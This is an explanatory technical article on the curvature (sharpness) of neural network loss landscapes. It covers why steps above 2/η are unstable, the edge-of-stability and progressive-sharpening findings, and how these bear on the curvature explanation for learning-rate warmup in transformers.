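# Loss sharpness during neural network training and learning-rate warmup in transformers

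## Learning rates, warmup and the curvature of the loss

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The learning rate scales the size of each change. The loss function measures the network's errors, and where it curves strongly, a large step overshoots, so the curvature limits how large the learning rate can safely be. Sharpness is a standard measure of this curvature. Learning-rate warmup starts training with a very small learning rate and raises it, usually linearly, to its full value. Warmup is routine in training transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A popular explanation is that the loss is too sharp early in training for full-sized steps.

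### The loss and the gradient step

The training loss L(θ), where θ is the list of all the network's parameters, measures the network's average performance over the examples in its training data. For a language model, each example is a position in a text, where the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. The loss is about 10.8 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, and about 0.7 for one that always assigns the right token a probability of one half.

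With two parameters, L is a landscape: the parameters give a position on the map and the loss gives the height of the ground. Nobody can picture the landscape of a model with seven billion parameters, but the calculus is the same. The gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent moves the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here η is the learning rate. It multiplies the gradient, so the same η produces a longer step where the slope is steeper.

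Full-batch gradient descent computes ∇L over all the training data before every step. Practitioners almost never do this, as Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, their study of the full-batch case. A language model's training set can contain trillions of tokens, so practitioners instead use the average gradient over a random sample, called a mini-batch, at each step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain that the mini-batch gradient is correct on average and that its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the number of examples in the batch. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error. Much of what researchers know about sharpness still comes from full-batch experiments, because sampling noise cannot cause a rise in the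 loss in those experiments.

### Transformers, momentum and Adam

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system. The model turns tokens into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between positions, then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The model converts the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

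Almost nobody trains transformers with plain gradient descent. A common addition is momentum, which replaces the current gradient g with a decaying sum of current and past gradients, m ← βm + g, and moves the parameters by −ηm. With β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of its original weight. Gradients that keep pointing the same way add up to as much as ten times the size of a single gradient, while gradients that flip sign from step to step largely cancel.

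Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, goes further and gives every parameter its own step size. It maintains two running means for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The suggested settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Both running means start at zero, so they are too small during the first steps. The hats mark the corrected values, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t.

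Because Adam divides m̂ by √v̂, making every gradient a hundred times larger would leave the step unchanged. Kingma and Ba show that a parameter moves by at most roughly η per step, except when gradients are very sparse. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals |g|, so (ignoring ε) every parameter moves by the full η, however small its gradient. Plain gradient descent instead moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. The learning rate at the very start of training therefore matters more under Adam than one might expect.

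Dividing by √v̂ also amounts to rescaling the loss landscape separately along each parameter before taking an ordinary step, which is called preconditioning. The curvature that matters for Adam is therefore that of the rescaled landscape.

### Linear warmup and one real schedule

In its usual form, warmup raises the learning rate in a straight line from zero to a peak over the first T steps:

η_t = η_peak · t / T, for t up to T

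Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, use a slightly more general version, η_init + (η_peak − η_init) · t/T. After the peak, most schedules lower the rate, often along half a period of a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the whole training recipe. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens per step. The learning rate rose linearly from 0 to 3·10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, then followed a cosine curve set to reach a tenth of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. The team stopped following the curve at about 4 trillion tokens and lowered the rate linearly to zero in a brief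 final stage on different data.

Those figures imply that the main stage of training lasted about 930,000 steps and that warmup took up about 0.2% of them, which is typical. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most works warm up for between 0.1% and 0.5% of their training steps. The original transformer warmed up for a much larger share, 4,000 of its 100,000 steps, or 4%.

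Warmup makes OLMo 2's first step 2,000 times smaller. The model's weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a first Adam step at the full learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴ would shift every weight by 1.5% of that standard deviation, based on a single batch.

Warmup did not make every peak rate safe, though. Walsh and colleagues also trained the same model with higher peaks. Runs at two, three and four times the original rate trained normally. The run at ten times the rate, 3·10⁻³, had several loss spikes during warmup and never fully recovered, and the team abandoned it. Curvature is the obvious candidate for what limits the learning rate.

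### The Hessian and sharpness

The gradient is the slope of the loss L at a point, and the Hessian describes how that slope changes as the parameters move. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L, with one row and one column for each parameter. Its entry for parameters i and j is the rate at which the slope in i changes as j changes.

Take a loss with two parameters, x and y:

L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²)

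The loss 10x² + 0.5y² forms a long, narrow valley. Its floor runs along the y-axis and slopes gently down to the lowest point at (0, 0), while its walls rise steeply in the x direction. Moving one unit across the valley from the lowest point raises the loss by 10, while moving one unit along it adds only 0.5. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 20 and 1, which are the curvatures across and along the valley. Cohen and colleagues use a quadratic with the same two curvatures as an illustration.

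Real valleys do not line up with the parameters. Turn this one by 45 degrees and its Hessian becomes

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| b | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Changing a alone, or b alone, now meets a curvature of 10.5. Neither 20 nor 1 appears in the matrix, but the loss still has those curvatures in other directions. If a and b increase by equal amounts, the curvature along that path is 10.5 + 9.5 = 20. If one increases while the other decreases by the same amount, it is 10.5 − 9.5 = 1. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix, and the curvatures along them are its eigenvalues. Every Hessian has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, as many as there are parameters. The loss curves steeply upward along an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue, is nearly straight where the eigenvalue is near zero, and curves downward where it is negative.

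Sharpness, written λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. The sharpness in the valley is 20 both before and after the rotation.

At the point (1, 1), the gradient is (20, 1), so a gradient step moves almost entirely across the valley even though both coordinates are equally far from the minimum. A learning rate of 0.05 brings x to zero in one step but reduces y by only 5%, so y needs about 45 steps to shrink to a tenth of its starting value. A larger learning rate would shrink y faster, but x would overshoot to the opposite wall, and once η exceeds 2/λ, which is 0.1 here, each step would land higher than the last. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for every direction. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) likewise compare training real networks at high learning rates to moving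 along a valley while bouncing between its walls.

This toy loss has the same curvature everywhere, but a neural network's loss is only approximately quadratic around any one point, and the approximation changes as the parameters move. Sharpness therefore depends on the current parameters and changes during training. Tracking it in a large model is hard because the Hessian of a seven-billion-parameter network has about 5·10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers instead estimate the Hessian's largest eigenvalue indirectly.

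Research on generalization, meaning performance on data outside the training set, has also used "sharpness" for a variety of quantities, often with the idea that a network that ends training in a flat region will do better on new data. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues describe the evidence for that idea as mixed. Studies of training stability don't depend on it. Cohen and colleagues (2021) use the term only for the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is the sense that matters for warmup, and make no claim that it is related to generalization.

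### Why raising the rate is a puzzle

Optimization textbooks have a clear answer to the question of how long a step should be. Suppose the parameters move against the gradient G with step size ε. To second order, the loss changes by

−ε|G|² + ½ε² GᵀHG

where H is the Hessian. The first term is the gain from going downhill, and the second is the penalty for curvature, which grows with the square of the step. McCandlish and colleagues note that the best choice is ε = |G|²/(GᵀHG), with the curvature in the denominator. At the point (1, 1) in the valley this works out at 0.05. At (0, 1), exactly on the valley floor, where the gradient points straight along the valley, it is 1, twenty times as long. The cruder rule of thumb that goes with this uses the sharpness alone: never step further than 2/λ, and aim for 1/λ unless there is a reason to do otherwise.

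The textbook procedure is to measure the curvature and fit the step size to it. It does not call for a schedule, fixed in advance, that starts near zero and climbs. Such a schedule would make sense if networks started in sharp regions and moved to flatter ones, but classical theory gives no reason to expect that, and small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent mostly move from flatter regions to sharper ones. When Cohen and colleagues tried the 1/λ rule in 2021, it kept reducing the learning rate as training went on and performed clearly worse than a constant rate that broke the rule. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) write in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that the success of warmup is "inconsistent with conventional optimization wisdom".

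They resolve this by allowing curvature to change during training. The sharpness depends on the path the parameters have taken, which in turn depends on the learning rate. On their account, raising the learning rate slowly can move the parameters step by step into flatter regions, where a rate that would have ruined training at the start does no harm. Kalra and Barkeshli later extended the argument to Adam, replacing ordinary sharpness with the sharpness of the rescaled landscape (preconditioned sharpness). They also found that in some networks the sharpness falls on its own early in training.

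Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*. They describe the mechanism of warmup as still "poorly understood" in earlier work and propose that warmup is necessary because training moves early from sharp to flat regions. In an appendix, *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) already treats the matter as settled and says warmup's primary effect is to gradually reduce sharpness, or preconditioned sharpness for Adam.

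These versions of the curvature account differ on how much of the fall in sharpness is due to warmup itself. In all of them, a transformer's loss is too sharp early in training for the peak learning rate, which would make training unstable, and warmup works mainly because it keeps the rate low until the sharpness has fallen, either by itself or because the rising rate forces it down.

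## Why steps larger than two over the sharpness are unstable

The 2/λ limit on the learning rate comes from a short calculation on a quadratic loss, where every step of gradient descent can be computed exactly.

### One parameter

Take a loss with a single parameter, L(x) = ½a(x − x*)². This is a parabola with its lowest point at x* and the same curvature, a, everywhere. The gradient at x is a(x − x*), so one step of gradient descent gives

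x_new − x* = (1 − ηa)(x − x*)

Each step multiplies the error, x − x*, by the same number, 1 − ηa. After t steps the error is (1 − ηa)ᵗ times its starting value, and its fate depends only on the product ηa:

| ηa | Multiplier | What the error does |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | between 1 and 0 | shrinks and keeps its sign |
| exactly 1 | 0 | vanishes in one step |
| between 1 and 2 | between 0 and −1 | changes sign at every step and shrinks |
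| exactly 2 | −1 | bounces between two points forever |
| above 2 | below −1 | changes sign at every step and grows |

The stability threshold for plain gradient descent is therefore a curvature of 2/η. When the curvature is a, a learning rate of 1/a moves x to the bottom in one step. A rate of 2/a doubles that step, so x lands at the same height on the other side. At any higher rate, x lands higher than it started, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer.

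The error grows faster the further the curvature is above the threshold. At 1% above, each step multiplies the error by −1.02, so it takes 35 steps to double in size. At 50% above, the multiplier is −2 and the error doubles in size at every step.

The threshold also falls as the learning rate η rises. During a linear warmup it starts very high, and a tenth of the way through it is still ten times its value at the peak rate.

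### Many parameters

With many parameters the error is a vector, e = θ − θ*, and the gradient of a quadratic loss with Hessian H is He. One step gives e ← (I − ηH)e, where I is the identity matrix. This looks harder because H mixes the parameters together, but the mixing disappears when we measure e along the eigenvectors of H. Multiplying by H simply scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λᵢ. The component cᵢ then follows the one-parameter rule:

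cᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ)cᵢ

*Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) uses this to write the whole path of gradient descent in closed form. As η rises, the direction with the largest eigenvalue becomes unstable first, and one unstable direction among seven billion is enough to make the loss on a quadratic diverge.

The valley with curvatures 20 and 1 has its threshold at η = 0.1. Here is what 20 steps do to the error on either side of it:

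| Learning rate | Direction | Multiplier per step | Error after 20 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | across the valley (curvature 20) | −0.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.09 | along the valley (curvature 1) | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 0.11 | across the valley (curvature 20) | −1.2 | 38 |
| 0.11 | along the valley (curvature 1) | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Starting from the point (1, 1), where the loss is 10.5, the lower rate reduces the loss to about 0.013, while the higher rate increases it to about 14,700. The higher rate makes slightly faster progress along the valley but diverges in the steep direction. Goh shows that the fastest fixed rate on a quadratic is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Here that is 2/21, or about 0.095, just below the threshold.

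Instability can take many steps to show up in the loss. Suppose training at η = 0.11 starts at (0.001, 1), almost on the valley floor. The error across the valley grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, but it starts so small that the loss falls for 17 steps, from 0.5 to about 0.014, before rising without limit.

### Momentum and weight decay

Momentum changes the threshold. The version already described, m ← βm + g followed by a move of −ηm, is Polyak momentum. To find its limit, imagine the parameter exactly at the edge, jumping forever between s and −s on opposite walls of a valley with curvature λ. The gradient has size λs and flips sign at every step, so past and present gradients partly cancel in the sum, which comes to λs · (1 − β + β² − …) = λs/(1 + β). To keep the bounce going, the step ηλs/(1 + β) has to equal 2s. This gives

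λ = (2 + 2β)/η

With β = 0.9 the threshold is 3.8/η, nearly twice that of plain gradient descent.

Nesterov momentum is a variant that evaluates the gradient a little ahead, at the point where the accumulated velocity alone would carry the parameters. In the same bounce, a parameter that has just arrived at s from −s has a velocity of 2s, so the look-ahead point is s + 2βs. The gradient there is 1 + 2β times as large, and the threshold is lower by the same factor:

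λ = (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

With β = 0.9, the sharpness threshold for Nesterov momentum is about 1.36/η, roughly a third below the threshold for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues (2021) prove that Polyak and Nesterov momentum both diverge on a quadratic when the sharpness exceeds their respective thresholds. In the valley with curvature 20, the highest stable learning rates are 0.1 for plain gradient descent, 0.19 for Polyak momentum and 0.068 for Nesterov momentum.

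Comparing gradient descent with and without momentum at equal η can mislead, because momentum with β = 0.9 makes steps along the valley floor about ten times longer. Some versions of Polyak momentum remove this effect by multiplying each new gradient by 1 − β, as Adam does. Steps are then ten times smaller and the threshold is ten times higher, 38/η. Adam's threshold contains the same factor but applies to preconditioned sharpness. *The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends the calculation to any optimizer that builds its step from a fixed weighting of past gradients.

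Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, moves the threshold too. With decay strength γ, gradient descent becomes θ ← (1 − ηγ)θ − η∇L. The multiplier along an eigenvector is then 1 − ηγ − ηλ, which reaches −1 when

λ = 2/η − γ

Kalra and colleagues give this derivation. Weight decay acts like extra curvature in every direction, so it lowers the stability threshold below 2/η. The shift is usually tiny. With a learning rate of η = 0.02 and weight decay of γ = 0.02, the threshold falls from 100 to 99.98.

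### From a quadratic to a network

For a network, the derivation applies only to the quadratic approximation that matches the loss's value, slope and curvature at the current parameters. If the sharpness there exceeds 2/η, gradient descent on this approximation will oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, unless it starts with exactly zero error in that direction. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on central flows that a typical random initialization has zero probability of producing such a start.

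The 2021 paper tested how much of this applies to a real loss. The team trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. At chosen points in training, they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation around the current parameters and continued gradient descent. When they switched before the sharpness reached the threshold, the two loss curves almost coincided. When they switched afterwards, the quadratic loss quickly blew up, while the real loss kept falling, though unevenly.

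The approximation does correctly predict when instability begins. In a run with η = 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction once the sharpness passed the threshold of 200, and the oscillations grew as predicted. The loss kept falling at first, as in the example that started near the valley floor, and did not spike until about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the threshold.

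The calculation cannot predict what happens next, because that depends on the shape of the loss further from the minimum. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022), in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, compare two toy losses. One is the quadratic 20x² + y², which has a sharpness of 40. The other is the tanh of that quadratic, which is almost the same near the minimum but levels off further away. With a learning rate slightly above 2/40, gradient descent diverges on the quadratic and stays bounded on the flattened version. They saw a similar difference in networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10 images, all at the same learning rate. Training diverged without nonlinear functions between the layers and converged with them.

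One consequence still holds on the real loss. Ahn and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a point with zero gradient whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, although it may pass through sharper regions.

The threshold is also less exact for networks than the algebra implies. Lee and Lee trained a five-layer network with plain full-batch gradient descent at five learning rates. Once the sharpness had come near the threshold, its median ranged from 0.90 to 1.62 times 2/η, with larger multiples at higher learning rates. They attribute the gap to the usual reading of the threshold, which assumes that updates keep pointing along the sharpest direction.

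With weight decay, the formula can be off by more, in the other direction. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, trained a small fully connected network with the settings from the example above, where the formula gives 99.98. The sharpness settled near 80, while the loss still went up and down as it does at the threshold. They attribute this to decay pulling the whole parameter vector toward zero, which itself changes the sharpness, an effect that a quadratic with fixed curvature leaves out. A sharpness of 80 is well within the formula's stable range, so a sharpness below 2/η is weak evidence that training is stable.

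Where the loss curves downward, λ is negative, so the multiplier 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at every learning rate and the error grows without changing sign. For example, a curvature of −1 at η = 0.11 gives a multiplier of 1.11, which makes the error about eight times larger after 20 steps. Lowering the learning rate only slows the escape, as *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) notes. This growth is also an instability mathematically, but it is no reason to use a smaller learning rate, because the parameters are moving downhill and the loss is falling.

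### The descent lemma

Optimization theory reaches the number 2 by another route, which doesn't require the loss to be quadratic. Suppose the curvature of the loss never exceeds some bound M in any direction. (Textbooks usually write L for this bound and call such a loss L-smooth.) The second-order formula for the change in loss then becomes an upper limit. After a gradient step,

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηM/2)|∇L|²

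This is the descent lemma. If η is below 2/M, the bracket is positive and the loss must fall at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/M, which is why textbooks prefer a step size of one over the curvature. The bound M only has to hold on a convex region containing the points before and after the step. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) state the lemma in this form in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*.

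The lemma guarantees that a rate below 2/M lowers the loss, but a higher rate may lower it too, because M accounts for the worst direction and the step may go in a different one. At the point (0, 1) on the floor of the valley, M is 20, so the guarantee covers only rates below 0.1, yet a step with a rate of 1 goes straight to the minimum. *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods* (Mishkin et al., 2024) replaces M with a measure of the curvature along the path of the step, which can be far smaller and so predicts progress better.

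Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) make this exact in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*. If D is the average curvature along a gradient descent step with learning rate η, the loss changes by −η(1 − ηD/2)|∇L|². If the gradient isn't zero, the loss falls when D is below 2/η and rises when D is above it.

D determines whether the next step raises the loss, while the sharpness determines whether small errors grow over many steps. In the run that started at (0.001, 1), D was close to 1 at first, far below the threshold of about 18, so the loss fell even as the error across the valley grew. Eventually the gradient pointed mostly across the valley, D climbed toward 20, and the loss began to rise.

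The lemma is hard to apply to network training because it requires a value for M. Measuring the sharpness λ at initialization and setting η just below 2/λ keeps the first steps stable, but that η can become too large if the sharpness then rises. If the sharpness falls instead, the initial limit on η soon becomes lower than necessary, as in the curvature account of warmup.

A bound M that covers the whole run would solve both problems in principle, but M can't be known before choosing η, because the regions a run visits depend on its learning rate. A bound loose enough to hold for every possible path would require a learning rate too small to be useful. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that the lemma doesn't apply even with a bound restricted to the path actually taken. In their full-batch experiments with standard image networks, the sharpness ended up slightly above 2/η at every reasonable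 learning rate, so the lemma's condition failed while the loss was still decreasing.

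## How sharpness rises and settles under full-batch gradient descent

Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness through whole training runs at many learning rates. In each run, it rose to the threshold 2/η, where η is that run's learning rate, and stayed close to it.

Their main test network, the small one trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units. They trained it by full-batch gradient descent with either cross-entropy (the negative log-probability loss that language models use) or squared error against targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They picked the learning rates so that the thresholds were evenly spaced between the sharpness at the start and the highest sharpness the network would reach with tiny steps. They then repeated the experiment on eleven small networks in all, three standard image networks trained on the whole of CIFAR-10,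 and a small transformer.

### The rise

At a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness of the test network stayed below the stability threshold of 600 for the whole run. With squared error, it dipped briefly at the start and then rose until training ended. This is an example of progressive sharpening, the strong tendency of gradient descent to keep raising the sharpness while it is below the stability threshold. Short drops do occur, mostly in the first steps.

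To find out how far the sharpness would rise if instability did not interfere, the team approximated gradient flow, the path gradient descent follows in the limit of infinitely small steps. The three standard networks were a ResNet, which has shortcut connections between layers, and two versions of VGG, a plain convolutional network, one with and one without batch normalization (layers that rescale activations using batch statistics).

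| Network | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness seen | Training accuracy when the run stopped | Learning rate needed to stay stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.4 | 2,227.6 | 99% | below 0.0009 |
| VGG without it | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | below 0.0008 |
| ResNet | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | below 0.0026 |

Only the first run finished, so the true peaks of the other two may be higher. Those runs became too slow because the method has to take smaller steps as sharpness grows.

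Training the first VGG without sharpness crossing the threshold would take at least 16,600 steps, while gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.16 took 329. The threshold at that rate is 12.5, about twice the initial sharpness, so training could start at the full rate and reached high curvature only later. Under the curvature explanation, there is no reason to warm up a network like this one.

The learning rate barely affects the path at first. Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against training time, defined as the number of steps times η, so 100 steps at 0.01 and 50 steps at 0.02 both count as one unit. The curves for different rates coincided until each reached its own threshold of 2/η, because gradient descent followed the gradient-flow path until then. This held for the networks built from smooth functions and for the three standard image networks. It failed for some networks with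 ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) and for the transformer, which drifted away from the gradient-flow path from the beginning.

### The edge

After the loss spiked in the test network's run at η = 0.01, it came back down and kept falling unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around the threshold of 200 for the rest of training.

Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. The sharpness hovers at or just above 2/η, while the loss fluctuates over short spans but falls consistently over long ones. The gap above 2/η was minuscule with squared error and small but visible with cross-entropy. It was larger at high learning rates in Lee and Lee's five-layer network. With momentum, the sharpness rose to the corresponding momentum threshold and levelled off there. The next few Hessian eigenvalues also rose and then levelled off, so the limit applies to more than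 one direction.

The jagged loss curve at the edge of stability can be mistaken for divergence, mini-batch noise or a catapult. In a diverging run the loss grows without limit, whereas at the edge it keeps reaching new lows. Mini-batch training also produces a jagged curve, but through sampling noise, which full-batch runs don't have. A catapult is a single large spike in the loss, after which training lands in a region flat enough for the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Lewkowycz and others (2020), who saw this in some runs that started with a sharpness already above 2/η. At the edge there is no such lasting escape, because the sharpness climbs back after each fall. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could view the regime as an endless series of tiny catapults.

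The small transformer had two layers and learned to predict the next word in WikiText-2, a standard language-modelling dataset. Its sharpness also rose to 2/η and hovered there at every learning rate. Training used plain gradient descent rather than Adam, and limited compute kept it to 15,000 steps, well short of full training.

### Cutting the learning rate

The sharpness stopped at 200 but could rise further at a smaller learning rate. The team trained the test network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000 and changed nothing else. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300.

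The rise in sharpness after the learning-rate cut shows that training was still pushing towards sharper regions and that the larger step had been holding the sharpness down. If the network could not have sharpened further, the sharpness would have stayed at 200. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent at the edge of stability to constrained optimization, because it lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at about 2/η or below. They repeated the cut on a ReLU convolutional network and with both loss functions. In every case the sharpness rose until it met the new threshold or training ended.

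This experiment changed the learning rate during training, so it is stronger evidence than the matching curves at different rates, but it only tested lowering the rate. Warmup raises the rate, which lowers the ceiling on sharpness, so a run already at the old ceiling would suddenly be above the new one.

Training with sharpness held near 2/η may also have a lasting effect. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) analyses a two-layer network with two-dimensional inputs, whose sharpness first rises steadily and then fluctuates around 2/η. The later gradient flow takes over from gradient descent, the flatter the solution it reaches. In this model, then, cutting the learning rate late would lead to a flatter solution than using tiny steps throughout, even though the sharpness rises again after the cut.

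### Earlier observations

Several groups had seen parts of this pattern before 2021. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) used stability to study which solutions stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the mini-batch version) can reach at a given learning rate η and batch size. Cohen and colleagues point out that the full-batch solutions in that study had a sharpness of about 2/η, although stability only requires it to be below that value. Progressive sharpening explains why it was so close to this limit. In 2019 Jastrzębski and others found that sharpness under SGD rises to a peak, which is lower at higher learning rates. They also found that sharpness rises further when they remove all movement along the sharpest direction, which suggests that oscillations along that direction limit it.

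In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) assumed that sharpness increases while training is stable and decreases once it is not. They called the point where training first becomes unstable the break-even point, and showed that with full batches it comes when the sharpness equals 2/η. Their experiments used only mini-batches. In one of them, a simple convolutional network reached a higher maximum sharpness when trained at a learning rate of 0.001 than at 0.01. Cohen and colleagues credit them with conjecturing the edge of stability for full-batch training, and were the first to test that conjecture systematically.

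### Where the pattern weakens

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls again near the end of training, once the network classifies almost every example correctly. The cause is in the loss function. For a problem with two classes, Cohen and colleagues use the approximation

Hessian ≈ average over examples of p(1 − p) · (∇z)(∇z)ᵀ

where z is the network's output for an example, ∇z is the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is the curvature of the loss as the output changes. It equals 0.25 when p is 0.5, about 0.01 when p is 0.99, and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Once the network classifies an example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its last layer, which drives p towards 1 and the factor towards zero.

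In a network trained to tell airplanes from automobiles, the part of the formula built from ∇z kept growing until the end of training, but the p(1 − p) factors shrank enough to bring the sharpness down. Squared error has no such factor because its curvature with respect to the output is constant, and its sharpness does not show this late fall.

This exception doesn't help explain warmup, because the fall in sharpness comes at the end of training and requires near-certain predictions. A language model rarely becomes that certain across ordinary text, where many next tokens are unpredictable.

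How far the sharpness rises also depends on the network and the task. Under gradient flow, it rose more in fully connected networks with four hidden layers than in those with one, and more with larger training sets. It rose less in wider networks, over a range of 32 to 1,024 units per layer. The team also fitted a small network to Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate more as their degree increases. The sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. When the rise is as small as it was for degree 3, training at ordinary learning rates may be stable throughout and never reach the edge of stability.

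The effect of width agrees with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the Hessian hardly changes during training under one way of scaling the weights. But Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) report in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* that the effect may not hold with squared error. The VGG and ResNet runs also sharpened greatly at widths used in practice.

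The dip at the start of training was slight in most networks, and more common with squared error than with cross-entropy. The exception was a network with both batch normalization and squared error, where the sharpness was high at initialization, dropped steeply as soon as training began and never returned to its first value. This happened under gradient flow, so instability cannot have caused it. One version of the curvature account of warmup relies on this kind of fall, called sharpness reduction. These experiments show that it can happen, but it was rare in the image networks they covered.

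### Why the weights make the loss sharper

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. The best-known theory of the edge of stability, the cubic model of self-stabilization, assumes that sharpness rises and explains only what stops it. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) states precisely that sharpness rises when the negative gradient of the loss is positively aligned with the gradient of the sharpness. This condition is close to a definition of rising sharpness and does not explain why the two directions align.

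A very small model shows one reason sharpness rises. It has two weights, u and v, and multiplies its input by both. With one training example, whose input and target are both 1, the squared-error loss is ½(uv − 1)². The second derivative of the loss is v² with respect to u and u² with respect to v, so the curvature in each weight increases with the size of the other. Small weights have to grow to fit the target, and as they grow, the output becomes more sensitive to further changes in them.

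If both weights start at the same value s, they stay equal, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 3s² − 1 and 1 − s². The sharpness starts at 0.99 when s = 0.1, falls to 0.5 when s reaches about 0.71, then rises to 2 at the solution, s = 1. The model reproduces both the brief early dip and the rise. With three weights, all starting at 0.1, the sharpness goes from about 0.1 to 3. This much larger increase is consistent with the finding that deeper networks sharpen more.

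Whether sharpness rises depends as much on the starting weights as on the depth. If the two weights start at 2, they have to shrink, and the sharpness falls from 11 to 2. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) also finds, in a solvable model, that sharpness rises from a sufficiently small initialization and falls from a large one. It identifies unevenly distributed label noise as a separate cause of sharpening that occurs only with mini-batches.

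Yoo and colleagues analyse the multi-dimensional version of this model, a linear network with a single neuron in each layer, and ask how the data affect the result. They define the difficulty of a dataset as

Q = Σ dᵢ²/σᵢ²

Here σᵢ is the strength of the i-th independent direction in the training inputs, and dᵢ is the part of the labels that the network has to fit using that direction. Q is large when the labels depend on weak directions, because the weights then have to become large to pick up a faint signal. Those same large weights also amplify the strongest direction, and that is where the sharpness appears. For two layers of equal size, the sharpness at the solution is at least

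(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q) / N

where N is the number of examples and σ₁ the strength of the strongest direction. The upper bound differs only in replacing d₁² with the sum of all the dᵢ².

Suppose there are two examples and two directions, with strengths 10 and 1. If the labels depend only on the strong direction, with d₁ = 10, then Q is 1 and the final sharpness is 100. If the labels also have a component of 10 along the weak direction, Q rises to 101 and the final sharpness to about 510, even though the strong direction and the labels' component along it are unchanged.

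The team found that Q grew with the number of examples in subsets of three real datasets, which would explain why larger training sets produce more sharpening. They also report that Q predicts the degree of sharpening in larger, nonlinear networks. The theory covers only linear networks and squared error, and it describes the solution that training reaches but doesn't explain each step toward it. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) proves that the sharpness of a two-layer linear network rises along almost the whole training path, as the norm of the output layer grows, until the loss is small. Yoo and colleagues object that the proof holds only under certain conditions and doesn't determine where the sharpness ends up. They are equally critical of Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024), who trace sharpening to outlying examples with opposing signals but do not predict how large the effect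 will be.

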